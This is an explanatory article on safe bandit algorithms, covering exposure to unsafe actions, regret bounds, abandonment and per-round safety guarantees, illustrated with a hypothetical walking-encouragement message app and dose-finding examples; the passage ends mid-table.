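# Safe bandit learning on people: why exploration needs limits when the same users or patients are met again and again

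## Bandit learning and what counts as an unsafe action

A bandit algorithm is a program that repeatedly chooses among options, sees only the outcome of the option it picked, and uses those outcomes to choose better next time. The name comes from the slot machine, or "one-armed bandit". A gambler facing a row of machines with unknown payouts can learn about a machine only by playing it. Statisticians first studied the problem as a way of assigning patients to treatments. *Bandits roaming Hilbert space* (2025), a thesis on bandit theory, lists uses in clinical trials, pricing, advertising, online recommendation and the search for chemical reaction conditions.

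A bad trial in the chemistry laboratory wastes some reagent, but in most of the other uses it affects a person, and often the same person is in the next trial.

### An invented example: the message app

A hypothetical app encourages people to walk more by sending each of its 1,000 users two messages a day for 70 days. For each message, the app chooses one of five types, A to E, so it makes 140 decisions per person and 140,000 in all. Types A to D cause an adverse reaction, such as distress that the person reports, in 1% of sends. Type E is blunt about the person's weight and causes an adverse reaction in 8% of sends. The app's operators have set a limit of 2%. The app starts with no information about these rates.

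Each message type is an *action*, or *arm*. The *context* is whatever the app can observe before it chooses, such as the hour, the weather or how far the person walked yesterday. The *reward* is the outcome the algorithm tries to increase, which here is 1 if the person goes for a walk within the hour and 0 otherwise. Suppose type A leads people to walk 20% of the time, and types B, C and D each do so 10% of the time.

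*Regret* is the total reward lost compared with always choosing the best permitted action. Sending type D instead of type A a thousand times loses 100 walks on average, which adds 100 to the regret. An app that sent only type D would have a regret of 14,000.

*Exploration* means choosing an action to learn about it even though another currently looks better. An app that never explores can quickly get stuck. Suppose it sends each type three times, and type A fails every time while type B works once. If the app then always sends the type with the best average so far, it will never send type A again, because type A's average stays at zero and type B's can fall towards 10% but never to zero. *A Tutorial on Thompson Sampling* (2017) explains more generally that a "greedy" algorithm, which only maximises immediate reward, has no mechanism for checking an option it has rejected too early.

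### How three standard algorithms choose

The simplest remedy is *ε-greedy*. With a small probability ε the algorithm picks an action at random, and otherwise it picks the one with the best average so far. If ε is 0.1, the app sends the type with the best average in 90% of decisions and picks one of the five types at random in the other 10%. *Regret Analysis of Stochastic and Nonstochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problems* (2012), a standard survey, calls this a simple and popular heuristic. Its weakness, as *A Tutorial on Thompson Sampling* points out, is that an action with almost no chance of being the best gets as many experimental trials as one about which there is real doubt.

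*Upper-confidence-bound* (UCB) algorithms steer exploration towards actions whose rewards are uncertain, an approach researchers call "optimism in the face of uncertainty". They compute a confidence bound for each action, which is the highest average reward that the data so far still allow, and pick the action with the highest bound. The bound is the observed average plus a bonus that shrinks as the action is used. *Are sample means in multi-armed bandits positively or negatively biased?* (2019) gives a simple version of the bonus, √(2 log(1/δ)/n), where n is the number of times the algorithm has tried the action and δ is a small constant that sets how cautious the bound is. With δ at 0.05, the bonus is about 0.77 after 10 tries and 0.08 after 1,000. A message type with a 10% success rate over 10 sends therefore scores 0.87, while one with a 20% success rate over 1,000 sends scores 0.28,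 so the app sends the less-tried one.

*Thompson sampling* picks each action with a probability equal to the probability, given the data, that it is the best one. For example, a trial of two treatments might start by assuming that every success rate from 0 to 100% is equally likely for both. If one treatment then succeeds once and the other hasn't been tried, the probability that the tried treatment is better is 2/3, so the next patient gets it with probability 2/3. As results build up, the probabilities move towards 0 and 1, and exploration decreases automatically.

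The three rules spread their trials differently, but they all use only the reward and have no term for harm.

### Poor actions and unsafe actions

In the message app, type D is a poor action because it gets half as many people walking as type A, but it stays within the limit on adverse reactions. Type E is an *unsafe action*, meaning one whose expected harm exceeds a stated limit, whatever its reward. We can therefore call type E unsafe without yet knowing how well it gets people walking.

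Suppose type E gets people walking only 10% of the time. An ordinary bandit will gradually drop it because it earns little reward, so the app's users get some protection by luck. If type E instead works 30% of the time, all three algorithms will tend towards sending it almost always, because they are built to maximise reward. An app that sent only type E would cause about 11,200 adverse reactions over the 70 days, compared with about 1,400 for an app that never sent it. The type E app's regret would still look excellent. Measured against type A, the best permitted action, it would be minus 14,000, because each forbidden type E message earns more than a type A message. A low regret figure therefore doesn't show that an app is safe unless somebody has checked the limit separately.

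*Safety by Design* (Dragazis and Pacchiano, 2026) models a drug dose as producing two signals, efficacy (the reward) and toxicity (the cost). The algorithm has to maximise efficacy while keeping toxicity below a threshold, and both usually rise with the dose. In the paper's example, a patient's inflammatory markers suggest a large benefit from treatment, but their kidneys work poorly, so a reduced dose may be preferable. A higher dose could be fine for the next patient, so whether an action is unsafe can depend on the context as well as on the action.

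*Safe Linear Stochastic Bandits* (Khezeli and Bitar, 2019) uses a different definition, under which an arm is safe if its expected *reward* reaches a set threshold. This is sensible when the reward measures what one wants to protect, such as the share of patients who recover. In the message app, a reward threshold of 15% would wrongly count the popular version of type E as safe and types B, C and D, which stay within the limit on distress, as unsafe.

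There is also a choice between limiting expected harm and limiting the harm that actually occurs on a given occasion. For a yes-or-no reaction the two come to the same thing: an expected rate of at most 2% just means that at least 98% of sends pass without a reaction. For graded harms such as toxicity they can come apart. In Dragazis and Pacchiano's model a larger dose raises both the average toxicity and its spread from one occasion to the next. If g is the strength of the dose on a scale from 0 to 1, m the average toxicity at full dose, κ a measure of the spread and τ the limit, they show that toxicity stays under the limit with probability at least 1 − δ whenever

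g × (m + κ√(2 log(1/δ))) ≤ τ.

With made-up values of m = 0.5, κ = 0.3, τ = 0.8 and δ = 0.05, a limit on expected toxicity allows the full dose, since 0.5 is below 0.8. The stricter condition caps g at about 0.65. This formula is a sufficient condition and may be more cautious than necessary, but the difference between the two doses is large enough to matter to a patient.

An action permitted under any of these definitions can still cause harm. If 1% of permitted messages cause an adverse reaction, a person who receives 140 of them will have 1.4 adverse reactions on average. A person, rather than an algorithm, has to decide which rates are tolerable, for example that 2% is acceptable and 8% is not.

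### From Thompson's patients to limits in every round

Concern about how learning affects people goes back to the start of the subject. Thompson (1933), in *On the Likelihood that One Unknown Probability Exceeds Another*, defended using data, "however meagre", to guide action that cannot wait for more. He objected to treating patients by a fixed scheme while evidence accumulates against one of the treatments. He thought a rule that shifted patients away from that treatment early would save "individuals otherwise sacrificed to the inferior treatment".

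Two years later Thompson (1935), in *On the Theory of Apportionment*, calculated how likely his own rule is to give the next person the worse treatment. If P is the probability that one treatment is better than the other, and Q is 1 − P, then assigning the treatments in those proportions gives the next person the worse one with probability 2PQ. At P = 0.9 that is 18%, compared with 50% for tossing a coin and 10% for always giving the treatment that looks better. The next person's risk is therefore 8 percentage points higher than if they were given the treatment that looks better, while the people who come later benefit from the information.

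Thompson tested the rule by shuffling ball bearings in a folded cardboard box to make the random draws. In one set of four runs, each with 40 imaginary cases, one treatment always failed and the other failed about half the time. The treatment that always failed went to 5, 9, 7 and 5 of the 40 cases. Thompson was pleased with how low these numbers were compared with the 20 cases it would get in an even split. Still, between an eighth and nearly a quarter of the cases in each run went to a treatment that could not work.

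He never used the rule in a clinical trial, according to *Adaptive Bayesian Clinical Trials* (Berry, 2025), a history by a statistician who has spent much of his career designing trials based on bandit methods. The therapy that is best for the current patient may not be the one that provides the most information about how to treat future patients, a tension Berry calls "earn and learn". He argues that patients in the trial bear the burden of learning and that their treatment matters as much as anyone's. He proposes more bandit learning as the answer. For two treatments whose success rates are equally likely to lie anywhere from 0 to 100%, he calculates that the best bandit strategy succeeds with about 65 of 100 patients on average, compared with 50 for any scheme that ignores the accumulating results.

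That is a valid argument for bandits, but it concerns an average over patients and measures success on a single scale. A strategy can raise the average and still give some patients a treatment whose side effects nobody would have accepted.

Robertson, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Response-adaptive randomization in clinical trials*, report that response-adaptive methods such as Thompson sampling remain rare and disputed in trials, while machine learning has adopted Thompson sampling very widely. *Some Bayesian Perspectives on Clinical Trials* (2026) says the technology industry rediscovered Thompson sampling in the 2000s. Mostly advertising revenue was at stake there, so an algorithm that occasionally showed a bad advertisement did little damage.

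Amani, Alizadeh and Thrampoulidis (2019), in *Linear Stochastic Bandits Under Safety Constraints*, argued that this tolerance does not extend to every system with humans in the loop. They reasoned that bandits suit systems that deal repeatedly with an unknown, random environment, such as humans. But some of these systems have limits that must hold "at every single round", including the early ones, when the algorithm has hardly any data, so existing bandit methods might not be directly applicable. They proposed a model in which each action must satisfy a safety limit as well as earn reward, and an algorithm, Safe-LUCB, that starts with cautious choices and widens them as it learns.

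Their emphasis on every round departed from earlier work that limited running totals. In the message app, a *cumulative guarantee* might cap the rate of adverse reactions across all 140,000 sends at 2%. Type E could then make up one send in seven, or 20,000 sends, without breaking this guarantee. The app could even direct those sends at the same 142 people, twice a day for ten weeks. A *per-round guarantee* rules this out because it requires that, with a stated probability, every single action stays within the limit.

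The 2019 paper by Amani and colleagues offers little evidence about people. Its example is an electricity system in which prices influence how much power customers use. The safety limits protect the grid, and the example includes no harm to customers from prices. Amani and colleagues call the model an abstraction. Their safety limit does not depend on past actions, which may be reasonable for a grid but leaves out part of the problem for people.

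### Four differences between a person and a data file

Researchers often test bandits on a log of past choices and outcomes, which they can replay as many times as they like. The case for limiting exploration on people rests on four differences between a person and such a log. One, that each trial is run on a person, is true by definition. The other three are claims about how people behave and how much data they provide, and these could hold in one system and fail in another.

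In the live app, every trial affects a real person, whereas nobody receives a message when a researcher replays a log and the algorithm picks type E. Sending type E 1,000 times to explore results in about 80 adverse reactions. Better choices later don't undo these reactions, and they may benefit different people.

People's responses depend on what came before. In the textbook bandit problem, each outcome is an independent draw from a fixed distribution, so the hundredth message of type A has the same 20% chance of producing a walk as the first. A person may tire of the message (*habituation*), or may take a blunt remark worse if they got another the day before. If that happens, the 1% and the 8% are no longer fixed properties of the message types, and a type within the limit in week one may exceed it in week six.

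An algorithm that learns on people can lose them or do them lasting harm. *Safe Exploration for Interactive Machine Learning*, by Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause, also from 2019, treats a general version of this problem. It represents decisions as points on a map, with arrows for the moves that remain possible after each. A decision can be safe in itself but lead only to others that may not be, so the algorithm counts a decision as safe only if a safe way back exists. With a person, there may be no way back. If someone deletes the app at the end of day 5 (*abandonment*), the algorithm loses 130 future decisions, and a lasting injury is worse. Abandonment also distorts the data, because if the people most upset by type E leave, its measured rate of harm among those who stay will fall.

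Finally, each person gives few observations. If the app splits 140 decisions evenly over five types, it sends each type 28 times. At a true rate of 8%, about one person in ten would have no adverse reaction in 28 sends of type E. At a true rate of 1%, about one in four would have at least one reaction to type A, and a single reaction in 28 sends is an observed rate of 3.6%, which is above the limit. With only one person's data, the app will therefore often mistake the unsafe type for a safe one, or a safe type for the unsafe one. *Pooling*, which means learning one policy from everybody's data, gives 28,000 sends per type, easily enough to estimate the average rates. It works less well if people differ. Type A would average 1% if everyone had a 1% risk, but also if 50 of the 1,000 people had a 20% risk and the rest had none.

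## Theory: how many unsafe actions an ordinary bandit takes

An ordinary bandit algorithm does not account for harm, but we can estimate how many unsafe actions it will take if we know its rule for choosing actions. Castellano, Min and colleagues (2021) call this number *exposure* in *Learning to Act Safely with Limited Exposure and Almost Sure Certainty*. Exposure counts every round in which the algorithm picks an unsafe action, even if nobody is hurt.

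Suppose the message app now counts a message as a success if the person engages with it, say by tapping it, because people tap far more often than they go for a walk. People engage with type A 70% of the time and with each of the other four types 60% of the time. The rates of adverse reactions are still 8% for type E and 1% for the rest.

### Exploration at a fixed rate

An ε-greedy app with ε at 0.1 picks a type at random in 10% of decisions, so it sends type E in 2% of all decisions, or 2.8 times per person over the 70 days. The chance that a person receives none is 0.98^140, or about 6%, so type E reaches about 94% of users at least once. The app sends type E 2,800 times in total and causes 224 adverse reactions, compared with 28 for the same number of sends of a safe type. About 200 of the 1,000 people have at least one of these reactions. The true figures would be slightly higher, because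 type E may by luck have the best average for a while in the first days.

An operator who watched only the overall rate of adverse reactions would see nothing wrong. The rate is 1.14% across all 140,000 messages, within the 2% limit, because the safe messages outnumber the unsafe ones by 49 to 1.

The exposure also doesn't fall as the app learns. The app sends type E about 40 times on both the first day and the last, when it already has more than 2,700 results for that type. Setting ε to 0.01 cuts the total to 280 sends, but these still reach about 24% of the users, and the app then needs ten times as long to collect the same amount of random data on each type.

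### The fewest tries a good learner can make

Better algorithms explore less as the evidence builds up. How far they can reduce it is the subject of a classic theorem by Lai and Robbins (1985), in *Asymptotically Efficient Adaptive Allocation Rules*, who wrote about slot machines but called clinical trials "a more worthy setting" for the problem. They considered algorithms that do well whatever the true success rates turn out to be. Over a large number of rounds T, any such algorithm must try each inferior action, on average, at least about

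ln T / KL

times. Here ln is the natural logarithm and KL is the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, which measures how quickly results from one distribution reveal that they did not come from another. For yes-or-no outcomes, if the inferior action succeeds with probability p and the best one with probability q, then

KL = p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q)).

With p = 0.6 for type E and q = 0.7 for type A, the KL divergence is 0.0226. An app that pools everybody's data has T = 140,000 and ln T = 11.85, so it must send type E about 525 times. Those messages cause about 42 adverse reactions, while the same number of safe messages would cause about 5.

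Each send of type E typically multiplies the odds that its success rate is 60% rather than 70% by about 1.023, so after 525 sends the odds are about 140,000 to 1. The algorithm needs odds that long because dropping type E could be a mistake. If type E's true rate were slightly above 70% and the early results were just unlucky, an algorithm that dropped it would lose reward in almost all of the remaining rounds. To do well in that case too, the algorithm must keep the probability of this mistake to about 1 in T.

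The formula grows with the logarithm of T, so most of the 525 sends come early. If the formula held exactly throughout, about 420 of them would fall in the first of the ten weeks.

The rate of harm appears nowhere in the formula. The number of unsafe messages depends on how close type E comes to type A in engagement:

| Engagement with type E (type A: 70%) | Sends of type E | Adverse reactions |
|---|---|---|
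| 40% | 62 | 5 |
| 50% | 136 | 11 |
| 60% | 525 | 42 |
| 65% | 2,049 | 164 |

An ordinary bandit algorithm quickly stops choosing an unsafe action that people dislike. It takes a long time to drop one that is nearly as engaging as the best safe action, because it needs many tries to tell the two apart.

Operators can avoid this exposure by excluding type E beforehand because of its wording. The theorem doesn't apply to an app that never sends type E, because it covers only algorithms that do well on every possible set of success rates, and such an app would do badly if type E were the most engaging. Castellano and colleagues prove that an algorithm can also keep its expected exposure finite, however long it runs, if it observes harm as well as reward after each action and drops actions that fail a test, though it will still try some unsafe actions.

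### What the formula means for one person's data

If the app learns separately for each person, T is 140 and ln T is 4.94. The formula then gives 219 sends of type E, which is more messages than the person receives.

The formula's figure of 219 type E messages exceeds the 140 messages that the person will get in total, which shows that one person's data are too few for the kind of learning the formula describes. Even if the app sent the person only type E, the odds in favour of the true rate would typically reach only about 24 to 1 by the last day. The figure does not mean that all 140 messages will be of type E. The theorem is *asymptotic*, so it describes what happens as T grows without limit and guarantees nothing at T = 140.

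In *Explore First, Exploit Next*, Garivier, Ménard and Stoltz (2016) prove that regret grows almost linearly in these early rounds, while the algorithm cannot yet tell the actions apart and picks them about equally often. After a transition, regret grows only logarithmically, but they say applications with many actions may never reach this phase. Their results on the early rounds require only that the algorithm does not favour particular actions from the start. An operator with reliable prior knowledge about type E could deliberately build in such a preference.

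They illustrate this with a simulation of Thompson sampling on six actions with success rates from 0.5% to 5%. Its regret, averaged over 500 runs, stayed below the supposed lower bound unless T was extremely large. The figure of 525 sends for the pooled app is therefore an order-of-magnitude estimate and could be higher than the true minimum at 140,000 decisions.

Splitting messages evenly over the five types gives each person 28 of type E. If 1,000 separate learners never got beyond this early phase, they would send type E 28,000 times and cause 2,240 adverse reactions, more than 50 times as many as the pooled learner. Real algorithms would do somewhat better than an even split, but pooling would still greatly reduce exposure if people respond alike.

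### When the unsafe message earns the most

Until now, type E has been the less engaging message, so an algorithm that learns well will abandon it. Suppose instead that people engage with type E 75% of the time, perhaps because a blunt remark is hard to ignore.

The safe messages are now the inferior actions, so the same formula limits how often the algorithm sends them. A pooled learner that matched the formula would send type A about 1,850 times and types B, C and D about 220 times each. The other messages, about 137,000, would be of type E and would cause about 11,000 adverse reactions. With more rounds, the share of type E would rise towards 100%, and the number of reactions per 140,000 messages would rise towards 11,200. The cruder ε-greedy app would cause fewer reactions, about 10,400, because it keeps sending safe types in 8% of decisions.

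Subtracting a modest penalty for harm from the reward is enough to stop the app from settling on type E. If one adverse reaction cancels w engagements, type E scores 0.75 − 0.08w and type A scores 0.70 − 0.01w, so type A scores higher once w exceeds about 0.71. But the app will still explore type E, as it would any other action that might turn out to be the best. Enough extra engagement can also outweigh the penalty. With w = 1, a version of type E that engaged people 78% of the time would score higher than type A, although it still caused reactions at four times the permitted rate.

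### Harm that cannot be reversed

Regret adds up small losses. For example, when type E has an engagement rate of 60%, sending it 525 times yields 52.5 fewer engagements than sending the best type would. Each round starts with the same person and the same options, so an algorithm can make up for a bad first week by choosing well afterwards.

This way of counting is sensible for missed taps, but not when one bad round can end the sequence. Suppose every round has a 0.1% chance of causing irreversible harm, such as a lasting injury. The chance of getting through 140 rounds unharmed is 0.999^140, or about 87%, so about 131 of every 1,000 people would be harmed. For each person to have a 99% chance of avoiding harm, the risk per round would have to be below about 1 in 14,000.

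If only type E carried the 0.1% risk, the number of injuries would depend on how often type E was sent. The pooled learner's 525 sends would have about a 41% chance of injuring at least one person. The ε-greedy app's 2,800 sends would injure about three people, and an app that settled on type E would injure almost 130.

Trial and error is a poor way to discover an injury risk as small as 0.1%. Ruling out such a risk with 95% confidence takes about 3,000 tries without an injury, and one person provides at most 140. A person's own data gives no clear sign of danger until that person is injured. With pooled data, the app can detect the risk sooner, but only after someone else has been hurt.

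### People who leave

Losing a user is a milder kind of irreversible outcome, and theorists have worked out how it changes the best policy. *Learning with Abandonment* (Johari and Schmit, 2018) models a platform that decides how hard to push a user, for example how many newsletters to send. The platform doesn't know each user's threshold, but it knows how thresholds vary across the population. While the push stays within the threshold, the platform earns a reward, which normally rises with the push. If the push ever exceeds the threshold, the user leaves for good. The platform wants the largest total reward, with later rewards counting somewhat less.

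Johari and Schmit prove that, if each user's threshold is fixed, the best policy chooses one level at the start and keeps it, rather than starting gently and pushing harder for as long as the user stays. Suppose the platform plans a gentle push today and a stronger one tomorrow. If the user stays, the platform makes the stronger push as planned, and if the user leaves, it has no decision left to make. Today's result never changes what the platform does, so the gentle push provides no useful information, and the platform might as well start with the stronger one.

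Cautiously probing a user's limit therefore has no value in this model, but the best policy can still drive many users away. The optimal push x maximises r(x)(1 − F(x)), where r(x) is the expected reward and F(x) is the share of users whose threshold lies below x. If the reward equals the push and the thresholds are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the optimal push is 0.5, and half of the users leave at the first message. The platform accepts this because it earns more from those who stay. Johari and Schmit note that their work does not treat avoiding abandonment as a hard constraint.

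If a user's tolerance varies from day to day, so that the threshold is drawn afresh each time, the optimal push is still constant but gentler, because every message brings a new risk of losing the user. With the same even spread of thresholds, and each round's reward counting for 90% as much as the one before, the optimal push falls from 0.5 to 0.24. At 99% it falls to 0.09, because a platform that gives more weight to future rewards has a stronger reason to keep its users.

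When the platform doesn't know how thresholds vary, it has to learn this from its users. In a simulation with 2,000 users, Johari and Schmit compared two UCB-style algorithms with a strategy that, in effect, pushes each of the first 110 users harder and harder until they leave, then uses the results to choose one level for everyone else. This strategy had the lowest regret, partly because it was given the reward for each level of push in advance. The other 1,890 users may do well under it, but the first 110 are used only to gather information.

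Exploring with an individual user becomes worthwhile when that user can give a warning. In a second version of the model, a user whom the platform pushes too far may ignore the message instead of leaving. The best policy then narrows down the user's threshold in steps but stops before finding it, because further probing risks more than it can gain. In the numerical results, this policy starts more aggressively than the constant one when the risk of leaving is low, and more gently when the risk is high and the platform cares enough about the future.

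Ben-Porat, Cohen and colleagues (2022), in *Modeling Attrition in Recommender Systems with Departing Bandits*, use a different model, in which a user who does not click on a recommendation may leave. Let P be the probability of a click and Λ the probability of leaving after not clicking. If all users are alike, the best action is the one with the highest value of

P / (Λ(1 − P)),

which is the expected number of clicks before the user leaves. The action with the most clicks per round can lose on this measure. In the message app, suppose half of the people who ignore a type E message delete the app, compared with 10% of those who ignore type A. With engagement rates of 75% and 70%, type E brings 6 engagements per person and type A about 23. An app that took departures into account would choose type A.

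Here departures push the algorithm away from the harmful message, but this protects people only to the extent that harm makes them leave. A person distressed by a message may still keep the app, and a patient may have no other clinic to go to. For such people Λ is low, and the formula again favours type E.

With two kinds of users, even the best fixed action may not be optimal. Ben-Porat and colleagues give an example with two categories of articles, in which every user leaves after ignoring one recommendation. The best policy recommends the second category for the first seven rounds and the first category after that. Users who keep clicking are increasingly likely to be the kind that prefers the first category, so it eventually becomes the better recommendation.

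The regret of a policy that sticks to one category grows in proportion to the number of users, but in this example, always recommending the second category loses only about 12 clicks per million users. How real people decide to leave is an empirical question that Johari and Schmit defer to later research.

### Whether varied users make exploration unnecessary

The calculations for ε-greedy and the pooled learner assume that the algorithm must send some messages in order to learn about them. Bastani, Bayati and Khosravi (2017) argue in *Mostly Exploration-Free Algorithms for Contextual Bandits* that this is often unnecessary. They are motivated partly by ethics, since it may be wrong to give a patient a treatment other than the one that currently looks best. They also note that an unsuitable advertisement may mean the "permanent loss of the customer".

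A greedy algorithm can predict the reward of each action from a person's characteristics and always pick the action with the highest prediction. In the first section's example, a greedy app got stuck because it rejected a good message after three failures. Variety among people can prevent this when the algorithm takes their characteristics into account. One message may look best for people who exercise in the morning and another for those who exercise at night, so the algorithm gathers data on both without ever experimenting.

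This requires *covariate diversity*. Whatever the algorithm's current estimates are, each action must look best for some of the people who arrive, and those people must vary enough for the algorithm to learn the effect of every characteristic. Bastani and colleagues prove that, with two actions and some standard assumptions, the greedy algorithm's regret then grows in proportion to ln T, the slowest rate possible. They also cite a comparison on 524 public datasets in which the greedy algorithm had lower regret than a wide range of bandit algorithms on more than 400.

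This is a serious objection to deliberate exploration. A greedy algorithm always gives each person the action it predicts is best for them, so no one is given a predicted worse action for the benefit of others. Where the condition holds, there is little reason to experiment on people at random.

Exposure can still be high. The proof relies on the greedy algorithm choosing each action in at least a constant share of rounds, so the number of tries grows in proportion to T instead of ln T. For example, if people's characteristics are spread evenly over a disc centred on zero, each of two actions gets half of the rounds. An app with only types A and E would then send type E 70,000 times and cause 5,600 adverse reactions. The algorithm keeps sending type E because it predicts reward and has no information about harm. In this model type E earns the most reward from half of the people, so most of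 these sends add no regret.

The condition also fails in some ordinary cases, such as when an action has a fixed advantage or disadvantage for everybody, like type A's extra ten percentage points of engagement. With more than two actions, the theorem no longer applies, and the greedy algorithm succeeds only with some probability. When it fails, it can keep choosing the wrong action forever.

Bastani and colleagues propose Greedy-First, an algorithm that starts greedily and checks whether it has enough varied data on each action. If it doesn't, it switches to a standard bandit algorithm that explores. Deliberate exploration was rarely necessary in their simulations. With covariate diversity, Greedy-First never switched in 1,000 runs. Without diversity, it switched in 69 of 1,000 runs under one set of assumptions and in 139 under another. When it does switch, it explores without any check on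 harm.

Their model also assumes that each round brings a new person, drawn independently from the same population, but in the message app the same 1,000 people come back 140 times. If the app learns separately for each person, the diversity has to come from changes in that person's circumstances, such as the hour or the weather, and these may not vary enough. The model leaves out habituation, the weakening of a message's effect on a person as it is repeated.

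A greedy algorithm can also do harm by not trying an action. Bastani and colleagues tested several algorithms on the records of patients taking warfarin, a blood thinner whose correct dose varies widely between people. The algorithms chose among three dose levels and received a reward of 1 for the correct level and 0 otherwise. The greedy algorithm had the lowest regret over the available data, but it never gave any patient the high dose. Very few patients needed that dose, so these errors hardly affected total regret. They note that the greedy algorithm would do poorly if mistakes with these patients were penalized more heavily than other mistakes. In actual treatment, every patient who needed the high dose would have received too little, and the algorithm would have collected no data that could correct the error.

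## Theory: what safety guarantees promise and what they cost

On the message app's first day, an algorithm that must keep every action within a harm limit can't tell which message types meet that limit, because it has no data on any of them. Imagine two groups of users who differ only in how they respond to type E. It causes an adverse reaction in 1% of messages sent to the tolerant group and 8% of those sent to the sensitive group. Until the app sends type E, its data look the same for both groups. The algorithm will therefore either try type E on the sensitive group as well as the tolerant one, or avoid it in both and never learn that the tolerant group would have been fine.

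The same is true of any *unrelated* actions, meaning actions whose results give no information about one another. Under a strict per-round guarantee, operators can then use only the *safe starting set*, the actions they know to be safe before learning begins. Castellano and colleagues, who assume no relation between actions, accept that unsafe events during training are "unavoidable". To go beyond the starting set, operators must either accept some unsafe actions to gain information or assume something about how the actions are related.

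### The price of finding out

Suppose the operators want 95% confidence that a message type causes reactions in fewer than 2% of sends. The simplest test is to send it many times and approve it only if nobody reacts. At a true rate of 2%, the chance of n sends without a reaction is 0.98^n, which falls below 5% at n = 149.

If the app sends all 149 messages on one morning to 149 different people, type E causes about 12 reactions. Sending them one at a time and stopping at the first reaction limits this to one, after 12 or 13 sends on average, but only if reactions show up before the next message goes out.

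The test also fails most of the safe types. A type with a true rate of 1% has only a 22% chance of getting through 149 sends without a reaction, and there is a 36% chance that types A to D all fail, which would leave the app with nothing to send. A test of 1,000 sends that allows up to 12 reactions is just as strict about the 2% limit and passes a 1% type about 79% of the time. But type E would cause 13 reactions before it failed, or about 80 if the app sent the whole batch at once.

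Certifying one type of message takes 149 messages. An app that pools data from all users can send that many in less than a tenth of a day. A single user gets only 140 in ten weeks, so an app that learns separately for each person cannot certify a type for anyone in that time.

### Inferring safety from a straight line

Safe-LUCB, which Amani and colleagues proposed in 2019, avoids this drawback by assuming *linearity*. Suppose a dose x causes an average side effect of μx, where μ is the patient's unknown sensitivity, and the side effect must not exceed 0.5. Suppose also that the benefit is proportional to μx, so the best dose is the highest permitted one. Because μ is the same for every dose, the result of a small dose gives information about a large one that nobody has tried.

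The operators first have to supply an upper limit on μ. If μ is at most 2, any dose up to 0.25 is safe even for the most sensitive patient, because 2 × 0.25 = 0.5. These doses are the safe starting set, and the algorithm begins by giving random doses from it and recording the results.

The algorithm then computes a *confidence set*, which contains all the values of μ consistent with the data so far. Suppose this set runs from 0.8 to 1.2. The algorithm permits only doses that would be safe for every value in the set. The worst case is 1.2, so the highest permitted dose is 0.5/1.2, or about 0.417. If the patient's true sensitivity is 1, a dose of 0.5 would be safe, but the data do not yet show this.

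Among the permitted doses, the algorithm picks the one that would earn the most reward under the most favourable value of μ. With a single drug, this means giving 0.417. With a combination of drugs, this rule favours safe combinations whose benefit is still uncertain. Each result narrows the confidence set, so the highest permitted dose can rise over time.

In the full model, x and μ are lists of numbers, and the limit is

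μᵀBx ≤ c,

where the operators know the matrix B and the limit c in advance. The algorithm observes the reward but never the side effect. It learns μ from the reward and uses B to calculate the side effect, so the operators must already know exactly how a patient's response in benefit translates into harm. Few doctors could claim that.

Caution also slows learning, because a small dose produces a small signal. If single measurements vary with a standard deviation of 0.5, narrowing an ordinary 95% interval for μ to 0.2 on either side takes about 384 doses of 0.25 or 96 doses of 0.5, both large numbers for one patient.

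Amani and colleagues prove a regret bound for the case where the best action lies strictly inside the limit and the operators know by how much. The starting phase then has to last only until the uncertainty is smaller than this margin. After that, the best action is among the permitted ones, and regret is of order √T, where T is the number of rounds. This is the usual rate for linear bandits without a safety limit.

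If the best action lies exactly on the limit, the permitted set never includes it. If the starting phase lasts T′ rounds, the remaining uncertainty is of order 1/√T′, and the algorithm loses about that much reward in each later round. The total loss is roughly T′ + T/√T′, which is smallest when T′ is of order T^(2/3), so the regret is of that order too. For T = 140,000, ignoring constants and logarithms, √T is about 370 and T^(2/3) is about 2,700.

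The slower rate applies to the dose example. Benefit rises with the dose, so the best dose, 0.5/μ, is exactly on the limit. The same will be true of many treatments whose benefits and side effects grow together. The slower rate also applies when a margin exists but the operators don't know its size. For that case, Amani and colleagues suggest a variant that estimates the margin as it runs. They give no separate regret analysis for it, but it had lower regret in a simulation. They leave open whether any algorithm can improve on T^(2/3) when the best action is on the limit.

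Linearity does not help much with the five message types. Chen, Gangrade and Saligrama (2022), in *Strategies for Safe Multi-Armed Bandits with Logarithmic Regret and Risk*, explain that Safe-LUCB does not extend to a list of separate actions, and that a related method requires actions that can vary continuously. An app can't send part of a message the way a doctor can give part of a dose. The operators could score messages on features such as bluntness and assume that harm rises in proportion to the score, but the safety of type E would then depend entirely on that assumption.

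### Inferring safety from nearby actions

A less demanding assumption is *smoothness*, which means that similar actions have similar effects. SafeOpt, an algorithm from 2015, uses this assumption to expand a safe region outwards from the starting set, and so does its successor, StageOpt. Sui, Zhuang and colleagues developed StageOpt with medical therapies in mind and also tried it on patients with spinal cord injuries (*Stagewise Safe Bayesian Optimization with Gaussian Processes*, 2018).

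Suppose a patient who receives electrical stimulation rates their comfort from 0 to 10, and the rating must stay at 4 or above. The doctor is confident that comfort changes by at most 2 points per milliamp. Tests show that comfort at 1 milliamp is at least 7. Comfort cannot fall below 4 until the current has risen by more than 1.5 milliamps, so every current up to 2.5 milliamps is safe. If tests show that comfort at 2.5 milliamps is at least 5, the safe range extends to 3.0. If comfort at 3.0 is at least 4.4, it extends to 3.2. The safe range grows in smaller steps as comfort approaches the limit.

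The "at least" figures come from a *Gaussian process*, a statistical model that predicts comfort at every current. Its uncertainty is small near currents that the doctor has tested and grows with distance from them. StageOpt next tests the most uncertain *expander*, a setting inside the safe region where a good result could enlarge the region. Once the uncertainty at every expander is below a chosen tolerance, StageOpt stops expanding the safe region and uses an upper-confidence-bound rule to find the most effective setting within it.

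SafeOpt expands the region in the same way but alternates between expanding it and looking for the most effective setting. With StageOpt, a doctor can ask only about comfort at first and measure the benefit later.

Sui and colleagues prove that, with high probability, StageOpt tests only safe settings and approaches the best one it can reach safely. That setting may not be the best overall. If low and high stimulation frequencies are comfortable but those in between are painful, an algorithm that starts with low frequencies will never reach the high ones.

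Sui and colleagues call the limit on how steeply comfort can change "quite mild", because many standard models imply that such a limit exists. But the algorithm needs the actual number. If comfort can really fall by 4 points per milliamp, the step from 1 to 2.5 milliamps could take the patient from 7 to 1, and the tests at 1 milliamp would not show this in advance.

Data from real treatments can look neither straight nor smooth. In a shorter paper, Chen, Gangrade and Saligrama (2022), in *Acting Optimistically in Choosing Safe Actions*, use infection rates from a dose-finding trial of an arthritis drug:

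| Dose (mg) | Patients with infections | Patients who responded |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16.0% | 36.0% |
| 25 | 25.9% | 34.0% |
| 75 | 18.4% | 46.9% |
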